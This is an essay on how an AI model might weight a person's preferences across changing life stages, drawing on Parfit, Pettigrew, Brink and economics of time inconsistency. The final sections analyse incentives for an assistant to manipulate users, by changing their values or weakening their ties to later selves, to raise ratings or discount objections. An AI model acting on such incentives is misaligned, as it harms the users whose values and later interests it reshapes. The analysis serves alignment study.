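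Bratman also allows that the standpoint from which people govern themselves may include policies about how to weigh considerations. If the person at stage 2 still endorses a policy of weighting the future as they did at stage 1, they could wait for the 100 units without acting against their own standpoint. But they would then be using stage 1 as the reference stage.

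## Letting one fixed stage set the weights

A developer can make an assistant measure connectedness from one stage and keep those weights for the rest of the person's life, without waiting for the person at stage 2 to endorse stage 1's policy. This fixed anchor prevents reversals caused by re-weighting because the same weights apply to every later choice.

If stage 1 is the anchor, 100 units at stage 4 are worth 71.6 units at stage 3 on every date. The assistant therefore accepts 100 units at stage 4 in exchange for 70 at stage 3. At stage 2 it refuses to sell them back for 69 units at stage 3, because those have a weighted value of 30.7 (69 × 0.445), less than the 31.85 (100 × 0.3185) it would give up. The person keeps 30 units at stage 3 and 200 at stage 4. Every trade the assistant accepts raises the same weighted total, so no series of trades can leave the person worse off at some time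 and better off at none. This argument doesn't depend on how psychological links fade, so it also works for weights that fail the multiplication condition. The assistant also stops putting off the course of study, since it plans at stage 1 to start at stage 2 and keeps to that plan.

If the assistant counts a stage's verdict, it must keep counting it after that stage ends. When the woman inherited her farm, keeping it scored 13 and selling it scored 5 under stage 1's weights. Suppose the assistant keeps those weights but drops stage 1's verdict once stage 1 is over. At stage 2, keeping the farm scores 3 and selling it scores 5, so the assistant sells, reversing the plan even though the weights haven't changed.

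So a fixed anchor works as intended, provided nothing drops out of the sum. But any stage would work equally well as the anchor, so we still need a reason to choose one.

### The earlier stage

The case for an earlier stage is most persuasive in Parfit's example of a nineteenth-century Russian who signs away his future estates to the peasants and makes his wife promise never to consent to revoking the gift. Knowing his ideals might fade, he tells her to think of him as having ceased to exist if he loses them. In middle age he asks her to consent. Parfit thinks she might well believe that he can't release her, because she made her promise to the young man, much as if she had promised someone now dead that she would help his children.

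We usually think a person of sound mind can release us from any promise we made to them. If I make you promise never to give me cigarettes, you may refuse when I beg for one, but only because addiction clouds my judgement. The middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife needs a different reason to refuse him.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore this and help her order fast food. Her case is like the cigarettes if she is merely hungry, and like the Russian's if she has come to care less about her health. With a fixed anchor, her first instruction keeps its full weight either way.

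The Russian case gives less support to a fixed anchor than it seems to. It concerns what the Russian's wife owes him after making a promise, and an assistant that has made no promise has no such obligation. Parfit also doubts that people can bind their later selves. If I say that I and all my later selves will help you, you can plausibly reply that I can bind only my present self. So the young man may gain a claim on his wife without gaining authority over the man he becomes. Her promise may also weaken as she changes, which is why Parfit supposes that the person who received the promise changes faster than the person who made it.

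Our reaction to the example may also depend on the young man's politics. Suppose he were a reactionary who made his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and who became a socialist at fifty. The connections between his stages could be just as weak, and her promise just as solemn, but I find it much harder to believe that she should refuse him. If that is right, part of our sympathy for the original promise comes from what he promised to do with the land, rather than from his having been young when he decided.

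Pettigrew uses the case of Fernando, who could sign an agreement committing a tenth of his pension to charity, to argue that connectedness depends partly on how close two stages are in their values. This helps explain why Fernando should sign. If only memories and the like determined the weights, the retired Fernando could get his way by wanting the money badly enough. If closeness of values matters too, his weight falls as his wish for the money grows more extreme. But Pettigrew measures closeness from the present self, which favours the young Fernando only while he is young. If the retired Fernando found a way out of the agreement, he could use the same reasoning to discount his younger self's generosity.

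### Whether later selves prefer the first plan

Like Caplin and Leahy, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer object to measuring a person's welfare by the first stage's ranking. They say it leaves a planner "forever guarding the perceived interests of the nonexistent former selves." Caliendo and Findley (2014), in *Commitment and Welfare*, reply that the later selves also prefer the first plan to what actually happens.

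Their consumer has the same lifespan, income and interest rate as the man who wished at 65 that he had saved more. But he discounts hyperbolically, giving a year τ years ahead the weight 1/(1 + 0.035τ). His welfare in each year is the logarithm of what he consumes that year. He knows his future income and when he will die, but he is a naive planner who expects to follow each new plan he makes.

Caliendo and Findley find in their simulations that, at every age, the person judges the plan he made at 25 to be better than the path he actually follows. They compare both with the life he would think ideal at each age. If he discounts the past as he does the future, the plan closes at least 23 per cent of the gap between his actual life and that ideal. The minimum is 30 per cent if he doesn't discount the past, and 6 per cent if he gives it no weight.

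At 40 he would rather have the plan and the savings built up by following it than be free to spend the smaller sum he has on his actual path. Had he followed the plan, he would abandon it at 40 if he could, but he would do so with those larger savings already built up.

Whether every stage prefers stage 1's plan depends on how many stages there are. The person with Ahmed's weights who spreads 100 units of wealth over four stages ends up spending a little more at stages 2 and 3, and less at stage 4, than stage 1 planned. Stages 3 and 4 prefer the plan. Stage 2 very slightly prefers what happens, because it gets to spend more and discounts the loss to stage 4. The same is true with five stages, but with six every stage prefers the plan. The published version of *Commitment and welfare* (Caliendo and Findley 2019) finds only that, in some well-known examples, the first plan can be better for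 every self if the number of selves exceeds a low threshold. In a draft, Caliendo and Findley say the threshold can be as small as three, depending on the application. For a single decision, the first plan may not be better for every stage. In the choice between 70 units at stage 3 and 100 at stage 4, stage 1's plan is worse by the weights of both stage 2 and stage 3.

I think the result is a good reason to keep the anchor fixed, but a weak reason to fix it at the first stage. The consumer's later selves wish he had saved even more than he planned at 25. A plan based on a somewhat later stage would probably suit most of them better, and mainly the youngest selves would object. The plan made at 25 does beat the path he actually follows, but many other plans could too.

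The model also leaves out uncertainty, which gives people a good reason to depart from their plans. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) studied contracts that committed people to going to the gym. Their estimates imply that offering the contracts made consumers worse off overall, and they found little association between taking a contract and being time inconsistent. So an assistant can't assume that people who ask to be held to a plan are protecting themselves against re-weighting.

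It is also hard to choose a starting date. A savings model can begin when someone starts work, but a whole life has no equally suitable date. Birth is a poor choice because a newborn has almost no memories or aims for later stages to share. If the anchor is the day the person starts using the assistant, two people with identical lives can get different treatment just because they installed it at different times. Someone who installed it at stage 1 will wait for the 100 units, while someone who installed it at stage 2 will take the 70.

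The date matters even more in an example from Carroll and colleagues. Bob doesn't want a system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them all the time. A system that always judged by his initial values would never show him conspiracy theories if it learned those values before the change, and would always show them if it learned his values afterwards. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

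The person the assistant serves also becomes less connected to a fixed anchor over time. In Ahmed's model, connectedness to the anchor is only about 0.05 after ten stages. This matters less for goods, because only the ratios between the remaining stages' weights affect a choice. The assistant would give up 100 units at the next stage for about 80 now, the same rate it uses for any two neighbouring stages far from the anchor, whereas the person's present stage would accept 65. The assistant is therefore more patient than its user, which may do the user no harm. The effect on verdicts is much worse, because the anchor's opinion about how the person should now live counts about 18 times as much as the person's own.

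### The stage that lives with the outcome

It seems natural to reply that the person who has to live with a decision should have the most say in it. Advance directives test this idea. In these documents, people state how they want to be treated if they lose the capacity to decide. Someone might use one to refuse resuscitation, or to insist on a vegetarian diet even if they later ask for meat.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that carers should respect such wishes even when the patient with dementia seems content. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a success. He thought people who can still reflect on their whole lives have the authority to decide how those lives should end. The bioethicist Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should attend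 to the interests the patient has now. She argued that people write directives without knowing what living with dementia will be like for them, and that many don't think about their lives in the way Dworkin describes.

Weighting by connectedness can't settle this dispute, because illness weakens the connection between the stage that wrote the directive and the patient's present stage. Whichever of the two sets the weights, the other's wishes get little weight.

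In *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) is reluctant to favour the self who wrote the directive. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as head. Each head may give their own projects some extra weight, but none is the real department. Similarly, a later self with dementia is as much a part of the person as the earlier selves are. He allows that the earlier selves may have a special claim over an estate they made sacrifices to build, but he finds such a claim less plausible when a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asks for meat.

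Pettigrew's most useful distinction is between beliefs and desires. Dementia can make people worse at predicting what their choices will lead to, but it is less clear that it makes their desires less legitimate. For twenty years he has helped run a club for adults with cognitive and learning disabilities, where helpers may explain how to get what someone wants but aren't tempted to choose different ends for them. These adults have no earlier self without the disability to compare them with. He suspects that such comparisons lead people to dismiss a retired lawyer's new love of colouring and dancing as a mere symptom of dementia.

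This is convincing for decisions about how the patient spends the day. An assistant could correct the patient's mistakes about consequences while following the patient's own goals. It helps less with bequests, since nobody lives with the results of their own will. We can't use it to decide whether to honor a refusal of resuscitation, because that decision determines whether there will be a later stage.

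Many ordinary decisions also affect which stage will exist. Pettigrew's Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her as she is now. But she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs, and that she would come to like the conformity of police work. Pettigrew gives police work a value of 2 for her past and present selves and 18 for the future police officer. Conservation work has a value of 6 for her past, present and future selves. If the weights add up to 1, police work has the higher weighted value only if the future police officer's weight is more than 1/4.

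Suppose connectedness between neighbouring stages is 0.65. Measured from the present, Aneri's future self as a police officer gets about 28 per cent of the weight, and police work narrowly wins. If the job changes her so much that the connection between her present self and the police officer falls to 0.5, that share drops to 23 per cent and conservation wins. Measured from the future police officer, her own share starts at about 48 per cent and rises the more the job has changed her, because her earlier selves get less weight.

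We could instead measure from the future conservation officer. She and the police officer would never belong to the same life, so neither could remember the other's experiences or carry out the other's intentions. If we therefore set their connectedness to zero, police work is worth 2 and conservation work 6. Each job is worth more than the other when we measure from the stage it would produce. We can't base the choice on the stage that will live with the outcome, because which stage that is depends on the choice.

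Deborah's case shows where this can lead. She has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. But if she conceives now, she will love that child so much that she will prefer having had them to having had any other child. She can truthfully say, "I'll be glad I did it", yet this seems a terrible reason not to wait.

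Pettigrew finds two mistakes in her reasoning. She leaves out what she values now, and she compares the wrong future attitudes. She compares how she would feel about each child if she had this one. She should compare how she would feel about this child if she had it with how she would feel about the other child if she had that one instead. The two options are equal on that comparison, so her present preference for waiting breaks the tie.

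A simpler example of his shows the second mistake. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate both, but chocolate slightly less. You can take the first pill and get the sorbet, or take the second and get the ice cream. Only the second choice leaves you glad that you didn't get the other dessert, but the first is obviously better.

There may also be no option that a person would be glad to have chosen. Pettigrew's Cheragh could write the novel she has been imagining for years, but writing it would raise her literary standards so much that the novel would no longer meet them. She would then wish she hadn't written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

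Pettigrew avoids these problems by also counting the stages that exist whichever option the person takes. This seems right to me, but it means the stage that lives with the outcome can't be the only reference stage when the choice determines which stage that will be.

### The view from the deathbed

Whatever happens, every life has a last stage, with the whole life behind it and little left to gain. We often suppose that dying people see what mattered and that we would live better if we anticipated their regrets.

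The evidence about these regrets is thin and anecdotal. The palliative care worker Bronnie Ware published a list of her dying patients' regrets, including working too hard and not living a life true to themselves. *Deathbed Regret Is Far*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, mentions a hospice social worker who had supported about 5,000 patients and couldn't recall any of them spontaneously expressing a general regret about their life. These reports don't suggest a common verdict that an assistant could apply to everyone.

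Even a sincere regret may be unreliable. Someone who saved for an emergency that never came may later think saving was a waste, though the risk was real at the time. A dying person who recommends following your dreams no longer has to worry about paying rent. And the last stage may be a few frightened weeks in hospital, like the weeks when Bill the atheist wanted a priest.

The dying know more than anyone else about how their lives went, which is a reason to use their knowledge but not to adopt their weights. If an old woman tells her assistant that her years abroad were much happier than she had expected, the assistant learns something about her welfare in those years, and it can use this whichever stage sets the weights. She is also closer to her seventies than to her twenties, but that doesn't make her twenties less important. In the four-stage savings example, if connectedness fades backwards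 as it does forwards, the last stage's weights lead the person to spend 13.2, 18.4, 26.9 and 41.4 units. This is the first stage's plan in reverse, and it is just as partial to the stage that sets the weights.

Nobody knows in advance which stage will be last, and predictions about it can change unrelated choices. Suppose an assistant must choose between 100 units at stage 3 and 70 at stage 4. If it expects the person to die at the end of stage 4, it weights each stage by its connectedness to stage 4 and chooses the 70, since 100 × 0.65 is 65. If doctors then predict that the person will live until stage 6, the 100 units are worth 31.85 and the 70 are worth 31.15, so the assistant switches to the 100, even though nothing about stages 3 and 4 has changed.

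### Resetting the anchor

An assistant could reset the anchor to the present every ten years, or whenever the person asks, and use one set of weights between resets. This might keep most of the stability of a fixed anchor while stopping it from becoming too remote.

A reset is harmless if the new weights are proportional to the old ones over the remaining stages, or if no choice arises on which the old and new weights disagree. Otherwise it can bring back a reversal. Resetting less often doesn't necessarily help. In the four-stage life, 100 units at stage 4 are worth 71.6 units at stage 3 by the stage 1 weights, 68.5 by the stage 2 weights, and 65 by the stage 3 weights. If the assistant resets at every stage, a trader can gain about 3.1 units at stage 2 and 3.5 at stage 3. If it resets only at stage 3, the trader can gain all 6.6 units at once.

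The assistant could instead apply the new weights only to new decisions and keep the old ones for plans already made. This would be worse, because it would have two exchange rates at the same time. At stage 2, it would give up 71 units at stage 3 for 100 at stage 4 under an old plan, but give up 100 units at stage 4 for 69 at stage 3 in a new decision. A trader could exploit the difference immediately, without waiting for the person to age.

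Letting the person choose when to reset is more appealing because it seems to respect both the plan and their freedom to change it. But at stage 2 the person prefers the 70 units to the 100, so they have a reason to ask for a reset just when it would overturn the plan. If the assistant always agrees, it is in effect using a moving anchor. If it agrees only when a reset is better by stage 1's weights, it will never allow one that overturns the plan in this way. A waiting period only postpones the problem. If the person asks at stage 2 and stage 2's weights take effect at stage 3, they can still abandon a plan to forgo 70 units at stage 3 for 100 at stage 4.

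The assistant could reset the anchor only when the person has changed a great deal. An old anchor seems most alien to them after such a change, but this is also the kind of change their earlier selves had most reason to want protection against. The Russian's loss of his ideals would surely count, and his wife would then have to give her consent.

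## Weights that favour no single stage

Resetting an anchor changes which stage sets the weights, but one stage still sets them at any given time. An assistant could avoid this by giving every stage of the person's life the same weight, or by calculating the weights from each stage in turn and averaging them.

### The case for equal weights

Equal weighting follows from temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a benefit or harm within a life makes no difference in itself to how much it matters. Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, points out that people can still discount a distant benefit because they may not live to receive it, or spend more in their prime because the same money brings them more happiness then. Neutrality rules out only a further discount for the distance itself.

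An assistant that weights every stage equally always uses the same exchange rate between stages, so it never reverses a plan, and the traders who exploit a moving anchor can't profit from it. But connectedness no longer affects the weights, which would stay the same even if a user forgot her whole youth and abandoned every aim she had then. A defender of equal weights therefore has to show that connectedness shouldn't matter, which is harder than showing that a stage's date shouldn't matter.

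Meghan Sullivan argues that rational preferences don't depend on arbitrary differences, and that timing is arbitrary because it doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer one experience to another. Podgorski objects that on several popular views, including Hume's, basic preferences don't need reasons. Even if Sullivan is right, her argument doesn't apply to Parfit's discount, which depends on how connected a person's selves are rather than on timing.

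Brink's argument about compensation does apply to connectedness. Critics of utilitarianism object to imposing a loss on one person so that another can gain more, because the first person gets nothing in return. Brink argues that this objection fails within a single life, because the person who makes the sacrifice later enjoys the benefit and so is automatically compensated, however much they have changed in between.

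Brink thinks stages are the wrong things to compensate, so he rejects the objection that stage 1 goes uncompensated when it makes a sacrifice that benefits stage 4. A momentary stage doesn't last long enough to receive anything in return. Longer stages overlap, so any moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and we couldn't say which one was owed compensation. He thinks the present self acts as a representative of the whole person, much as a few officials act for a nation.

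This answer works well against someone who treats stages as separate claimants, but less well against Parfit. Connectedness can hold between any two days, so weighting by it doesn't require sharp boundaries between stages. Parfit also denies that being the same person is what justifies concern, so he needn't accept that it guarantees compensation. But Brink does raise a problem for Parfit's modest conclusion that people may care less about a weakly connected stage. If concern should be proportional to the relations that justify it, people would be required to care less about such a stage, not merely allowed to.

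An assistant can treat the stages impartially without adding up their goods. Suppose one option gives three stages 50 units each and another gives them 100, 90 and 0. The second has the higher total, but a rule that gives priority to the worst-off stage would choose the first. Neither rule favours a stage because of its date. Brink therefore treats neutrality as only one form of impartiality between times.

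### The alienation objection

Pettigrew observes that giving all selves equal weight makes a person's choice a kind of utilitarianism, with selves in place of people, and so open to a familiar objection to utilitarianism. The person would experience the theory's instructions as what the philosopher Peter Railton calls "an alien set of demands". Pettigrew says it is little comfort to the present self that the distant selves are his own if he doesn't recognise himself in them.

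Moralists have an answer to the original complaint. In Bernard Williams's example, a partly fictional Gauguin abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. If he protests that his duties to them feel alien, many people will reply that morality is supposed to take us beyond our own point of view. Pettigrew thinks this answer isn't available here, because there is nothing immoral or confused about wanting a theory of decision that stays within the decision-maker's point of view.

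The best reply to Pettigrew is that people can also feel alienated from decisions they made long ago. Brink's earlier paper *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) mentions young radicals who can predict that middle age and parenthood will make them value comfort and security. At 25, such a woman may find it alienating to save for a comfortable house. But if she doesn't save, then at 55 she has to live with the choices of someone whose values seem just as alien, and she can't change them. Weighting by connectedness to the present reduces alienation while people are deciding but risks more of it later. Equal weights would still leave some alienation, but it wouldn't all fall on the later stages, which had no say in the decision.

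This reply works better for goods than for verdicts. The woman at 25 needn't share her later tastes to accept that misery at 55 will be as bad as misery now. Equal weights for verdicts are much harder to accept, because Hare's classics graduate would have to give his boyhood wish to drive trains the same weight as his present ambitions. The three earlier stages of Brenda, the atheist who converts shortly before she dies, would outvote her final stage by 3 to 1, compared with only 1.41 to 1 under connectedness weighting.

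Pettigrew's objection also concerns people who decide for themselves. Marginal Revolution's *One Life to Lead, and Scheffler's stance on time neutrality* (2025), a blog post about the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, suggests that neutrality might govern impersonal judgements of what is best without governing individuals' own decisions. An assistant's choices don't clearly belong to either category, because the assistant judges what is best for someone else, but in matters she could have decided herself. The suggestion most strongly supports equal weights where she has no settled view and has left the matter to the assistant, as she might with the details of her pension.

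### Averaging over every reference stage

The second rule keeps connectedness. The assistant calculates V_a(x) from each of the n stages and takes the average:

(1/n) Σ_a V_a(x) = (1/n) Σ_s C(s) · u_s(x), where C(s) = Σ_a c(a,s)

A stage's weight is therefore its total connectedness to the life, including its connectedness of 1 to itself. (Dividing by n doesn't affect the ranking.) Suppose a life has three stages and connectedness halves with each stage of distance in either direction.

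| Reference stage | Weight of stage 1 | Weight of stage 2 | Weight of stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Stage 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stage 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1.75 | 2 | 1.75 |

Stage 2 gets the most weight because it has a close neighbour on each side.

The result can be close to equal weighting. If connectedness in the four-stage life fades backwards as it does forwards, the totals for stages 1 to 4 are 2.41, 2.75, 2.75 and 2.41. With these weights, the person who spreads 100 units of wealth over that life would spend 23.4, 26.6, 26.6 and 23.4 units. With stage 1's weights alone, the person would plan to spend 41.4 units in the first stage and leave 13.2 for the last.

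Caliendo and Findley derive the same kind of weights for a life in continuous time, following Caplin and Leahy's proposal to count every self's ranking. If a life lasts T years, the weight of the moment t years after it starts is

D(t) = (1/ρ_B)(1 − e^(−ρ_B(T−t))) + (1/ρ_F)(1 − e^(−ρ_F·t))

where ρ_F is the rate at which each self discounts the future and ρ_B the rate at which it discounts the past. The first term adds up the weights that later selves give to t when they look back, and the second adds up the weights that earlier selves give to it when they look forward.

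When the two rates are equal, D(t) peaks at T/2, because the midpoint is closest, on average, to all the selves. The peak moves to the start of life if people don't discount the past at all, and to the end if they give the past no weight. For the man who lives from 25 to 80 and discounts at 2 per cent in both directions, the peak is at age 52.5, where a year counts about 27 per cent more than at either end.

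Caliendo and Findley find that under the best plan by these weights, the man would save about twice as much by retirement as he actually does. At 65, he wishes he had saved three times as much. His retirement years get about 26 per cent of the total weight, which is more than they get when judged from age 25 and less than when judged from age 65.

It may be hard to make him follow this plan. If he can borrow at the interest rate his savings earn, he can cancel out any compulsory saving by borrowing more, and he will want to, given his weights at 25. Caliendo and Findley note that compulsory saving does shift consumption to later years if borrowing costs more than savings earn. This shift is an improvement according to the average, though a loss according to the first self's ranking. An assistant that saved for him according to the average would therefore also need some control over his borrowing.

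### What the average depends on

The average is time consistent only if past stages remain reference stages, because the totals are then the same on every date and no plan reverses. If the assistant instead averages only over present and future stages, the weight of stage 3 relative to stage 2 in the three-stage life rises from 1.75/2, or 0.875, at stage 1 to 1 at stage 2. By then, only stages 2 and 3 are reference stages, and each has a total weight of 1.5.

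A trader could exploit this. At stage 1 the assistant would give up 100 units at stage 3 for 88 at stage 2, and at stage 2 it would buy them back for 99. The person would lose 11 units at stage 2 and gain nothing. These weights halve with each period, so they satisfy the multiplication condition, and a moving anchor would have been safe for goods. The inconsistency comes entirely from averaging over a shrinking set of stages.

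If past reference stages stay in the average, the average still depends on how we divide the life. Suppose we split stage 1 into two halves that are fully connected to each other and as connected to stages 2 and 3 as before. Two of the four reference stages are now in the first part of life, and the weight of goods in that part rises to 2.75, against 2.5 for stage 2 and 2 for stage 3. Goods in the first part used to count for less than goods in stage 2 and now count for more, though nothing about the person has changed. Equal weights avoid this problem for goods, since splitting a stage also splits its goods, but not for verdicts, because two halves of a stage with the same opinion would get two votes.

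We could let every year count equally as a reference stage, as Caliendo and Findley's formula does. That gives a definite answer, but a decade of routine has as much influence on the weights as a decade in which the person changed career, country and religion. Brink's point about overlapping stages is a bigger problem for this approach than for Parfit's, because an average requires us to count the stages as well as compare them.

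The scale of each set of weights also matters when we average over all three stages, though it doesn't when we use a single reference stage. If we make each set sum to 1 before averaging, the weight of stage 3 relative to stage 2 becomes 0.9 instead of 0.875.

The average also changes with the length of the life. With three stages, 100 units at stage 2 are better than 98 at stage 3, by 200 to 171.5. If doctors then predict that the person will live for five stages, stage 3 becomes the middle stage and the 98 units are better, by 245 to 237.5. Using the last stage as the fixed anchor had the same defect.

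The preference for mid-life is the most puzzling feature, because the person may never have had it. She may favour her thirties at 30 and her seventies at 70, yet the assistant would favour her fifties at both ages. Podgorski would classify this as an uncentred time bias, which favours particular dates whatever the current date is. His example is Garfield, who would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on a Tuesday than with anaesthetic on a Monday, though Garfield holds that preference himself.

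The middle of a life is closest to the rest of it, but that doesn't make its pain matter more. If several villages lie along a road, the middle one's closeness to the others is a reason to build the hospital there, not to treat its residents' illnesses as more important. The average gives an old woman's pain less weight partly because she has no later stages to be close to. The average does no better with verdicts, since in Brenda's case her dying wish would lose by about 3.3 to 1 on the totals for the four-stage life, a wider margin than under equal weights.

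### Evaluators who discount at different rates

Economists have studied a similar problem in groups. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple, Constantine and Patience, who make joint decisions by adding up their valuations. Each day's delay multiplies the value of a benefit by 0.5 for Constantine and by 0.8 for Patience. Together they prefer 10 units each today to 15 each tomorrow, because the combined values are 20 and 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they prefer the 15, because the values are then 13.35 and 13. Each of them has consistent preferences over time, but as a couple they will plan to wait for the 15 and then, a day later, choose the 10.

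Jackson and Yariv prove that the problem is general. If a rule combines the rankings of people with different discount rates, always respects their unanimous preferences, and produces a smooth and time-consistent ranking, it must follow one person's discount rate and ignore everybody else's. In a laboratory experiment where subjects chose payments for other people who discounted at different rates, three-quarters of the subjects made time-inconsistent choices that favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time consistent.

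The theorem's definition of "time consistent" includes delay consistency, which means that postponing two benefits equally must never change which is better. *Collective intertemporal choice* points out that keeping to an optimal plan and stationarity coincide for individuals who discount exponentially but have very different implications for groups. Constantine and Patience could keep to their plans by always using the weights from the day they started. Patience's share of the weight would then grow, reaching 62 per cent for benefits one day after the start and 99 per cent after ten days. So a group can keep to a compromise plan without a dictator, but only if it gives up stationarity.

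Jackson and Yariv, in *Collective Time Preferences*, conclude that decision-makers with several "personalities" must also be time inconsistent. Ahmed's model of fading links fits this description. Its memories and traits survive at rates of 50 and 80 per cent, the same as Constantine's and Patience's discount factors. So each stage in the four-stage life behaves like the couple even before we combine it with any other stage.

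The theorem applies less well to the stages themselves. Stages can disagree about the life as a whole even if they discount the future at the same rate. Stage 2 also gives its own goods more weight than stage 1's, which violates the theorem's assumption that every evaluator prefers a given benefit sooner. The theorem applies directly only where stages discount the same future at different rates, as an impatient young man and his more patient older self might.

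The average over all stages violates delay consistency, as a compromise in a group must. In the three-stage life, moving a benefit from stage 1 to stage 2 raises its weight by a seventh, and moving it from stage 2 to stage 3 lowers it by an eighth. The average is still time consistent in the sense relevant to plan reversals, because the assistant uses the same totals on every date.

Letting the stages vote wouldn't be an improvement. Jackson and Yariv prove that voting rules without a dictator lead to cycles among consumption plans unless the choice of plans is severely restricted. Three stages with halving weights can also produce a cycle.

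| Option (goods at stages 1, 2, 3) | Value from stage 1 | Value from stage 2 | Value from stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (60, 40, 0) | 80 | 70 | 35 |
| B (0, 60, 40) | 40 | 80 | 70 |
| C (50, 0, 60) | 65 | 55 | 72.5 |

Stages 2 and 3 prefer B to A, stages 1 and 3 prefer C to B, and stages 1 and 2 prefer A to C. Whichever option the assistant chooses, a majority of stages prefers another. Averaging avoids this cycle because it counts how strongly each stage prefers an option, and it selects C.

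### Caring about how later selves fare overall

So far u_s has stood for a stage's goods or its verdict, but it could also stand for the stage's overall well-being, which includes its concern for later stages. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a forward-looking person should care about her future selves' overall well-being. If a woman wins a holiday that starts in two weeks, she is already better off next week, because next week's self also cares about the holiday. A model in which she counts only the enjoyment of each moment leaves out the concern that next week's self has for later stages.

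Galperti and Strulovici prove that a person who takes such an interest in all their later selves will be time inconsistent, provided their preferences look the same from every present. Suppose that each stage counts its own goods fully, the next stage's well-being at a half and the well-being of the stage after that at a quarter. In a three-stage life with goods g1, g2 and g3:

- Stage 3's well-being is g3.
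- Stage 2's well-being is g2 + 0.5·g3.
- Stage 1's well-being is g1 + 0.5·(g2 + 0.5·g3) + 0.25·g3, which comes to g1 + 0.5·g2 + 0.5·g3.

Stage 1 gives goods at stages 2 and 3 equal weight, but stage 2 gives stage 3's goods only half the weight of its own. At stage 1 the person would therefore plan to give up 80 units at stage 2 for 100 at stage 3, but then change their mind at stage 2. Weights that halve with each stage cause no such reversal when they apply directly to goods. Here, however, stage 1 counts stage 3's goods twice, once directly and once through stage 2's concern for them. The reversal comes from stage 1's direct concern for stage 3, and the person would be time consistent if stage 1 cared directly only about stage 2.

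Galperti and Strulovici think this makes the first self's ranking a more reasonable measure of welfare than it seems, since the ranking may already include direct concern for every later self. This partly answers Caplin and Leahy's complaint about the dictatorship of the present. But the first self can still discount that concern steeply, and Galperti and Strulovici's theory leaves out past well-being.

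Their distinction also affects equal weighting. If an assistant adds up the three stages' overall well-being with equal weights, the total is g1 + 1.5·g2 + 2·g3. A unit of goods at stage 3 then counts twice as much as one at stage 1, because the sum includes the earlier stages' concern for stage 3 as well as stage 3's own well-being. To treat the stages' goods equally, the assistant has to leave each stage's concern for the others out of its measure of that stage's well-being.

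## How influence on the person changes the weights

How much a woman of sixty shares with herself at forty depends on what happens to her in between. Anyone who influences the person she becomes, including an assistant she consults every day, therefore affects the weights. The rules that use connectedness have so far treated it as a fact for the assistant to measure, without accounting for the assistant's own effect on it.

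The influence can be innocent. Suppose a woman's links would fade as in Ahmed's model, but her assistant often shows her old photographs and diary entries, so her memories come to last as long as her traits. Her connectedness is then 0.8 over one period and 0.64 over two, instead of 0.65 and 0.445. Without these reminders, the assistant would have advised her at stage 2 to take 70 units at stage 3 rather than wait for 100 at stage 4, because taking the 70 was slightly better. With the reminders, waiting is better by 64 to 56, so the assistant now advises her to wait.

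### Lowering the weight of a stage that suffers

Suppose a woman can take out a loan that gives 4 units of welfare to her present stage and takes 10 from a later one. If she declines, both stages get 0. The later stage has a weight of 0.5, so the loan's weighted total is 4 − 5 = −1, and the assistant advises against it.

Now suppose that in the years between, someone leads her to drop most of her friends, aims and habits, so that the later stage's weight is only 0.1. The loan is then worth 4 − 1 = 3, although the later stage still loses 10 units. An assistant that compares whole courses of action would rank the loan with the influence above no loan, and no loan above the loan without it.

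Normalising the weights so that they sum to 1 doesn't remove the assistant's incentive to cut the later stage's weight. The value of the loan still rises, from −0.67 to 2.73 instead of from −1 to 3. Normalising can even create such an incentive. If the later stage would gain 2 units rather than lose 10, cutting its weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the total without normalising from 5 to 4.2, so the assistant has no reason to do it. With normalising, the total is a weighted average, and it rises from 3.33 to 3.82 because the later stage gains less than the present one.

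Steuwer thinks we should care about a later stage's suffering however little it shares with us, and the loan gives us another reason to agree with him about goods. But the assistant can also use this method to discount verdicts. If a later stage would object to a plan, the assistant can reduce the weight of the objection by changing the person so that the later stage has little connection to the present one.

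### What each rule rewards

Carroll and colleagues formalize such incentives. A standard reinforcement-learning problem has states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a single reward function that scores each step. Their version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this cognitive state as well as the world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and two of these functions may score the same step differently, so the developer has to decide which scores to add up. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

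An assistant with a moving anchor serves whichever stage of the person is present, and that alone gives it no reason to please the next stage. But developers judge assistants over time, perhaps by ratings or renewed subscriptions, and each rating comes from the stage then present. The assistant can therefore do well by making the next stage easy to please. Carroll and colleagues call the total of these ratings the "real-time reward" objective. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and scores the first one at −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at 100. After three steps the system's total is 100, which is higher than if it had not influenced him.

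They also prove a general result for cases where the person's values can change only once and can't change back. If the average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will always bring the change about. Connectedness gives the assistant another way to raise its score. The next present's total includes the person's concern, at that time, for her later stages, so the assistant can increase the total by weakening her ties to any later stage that will be badly off.

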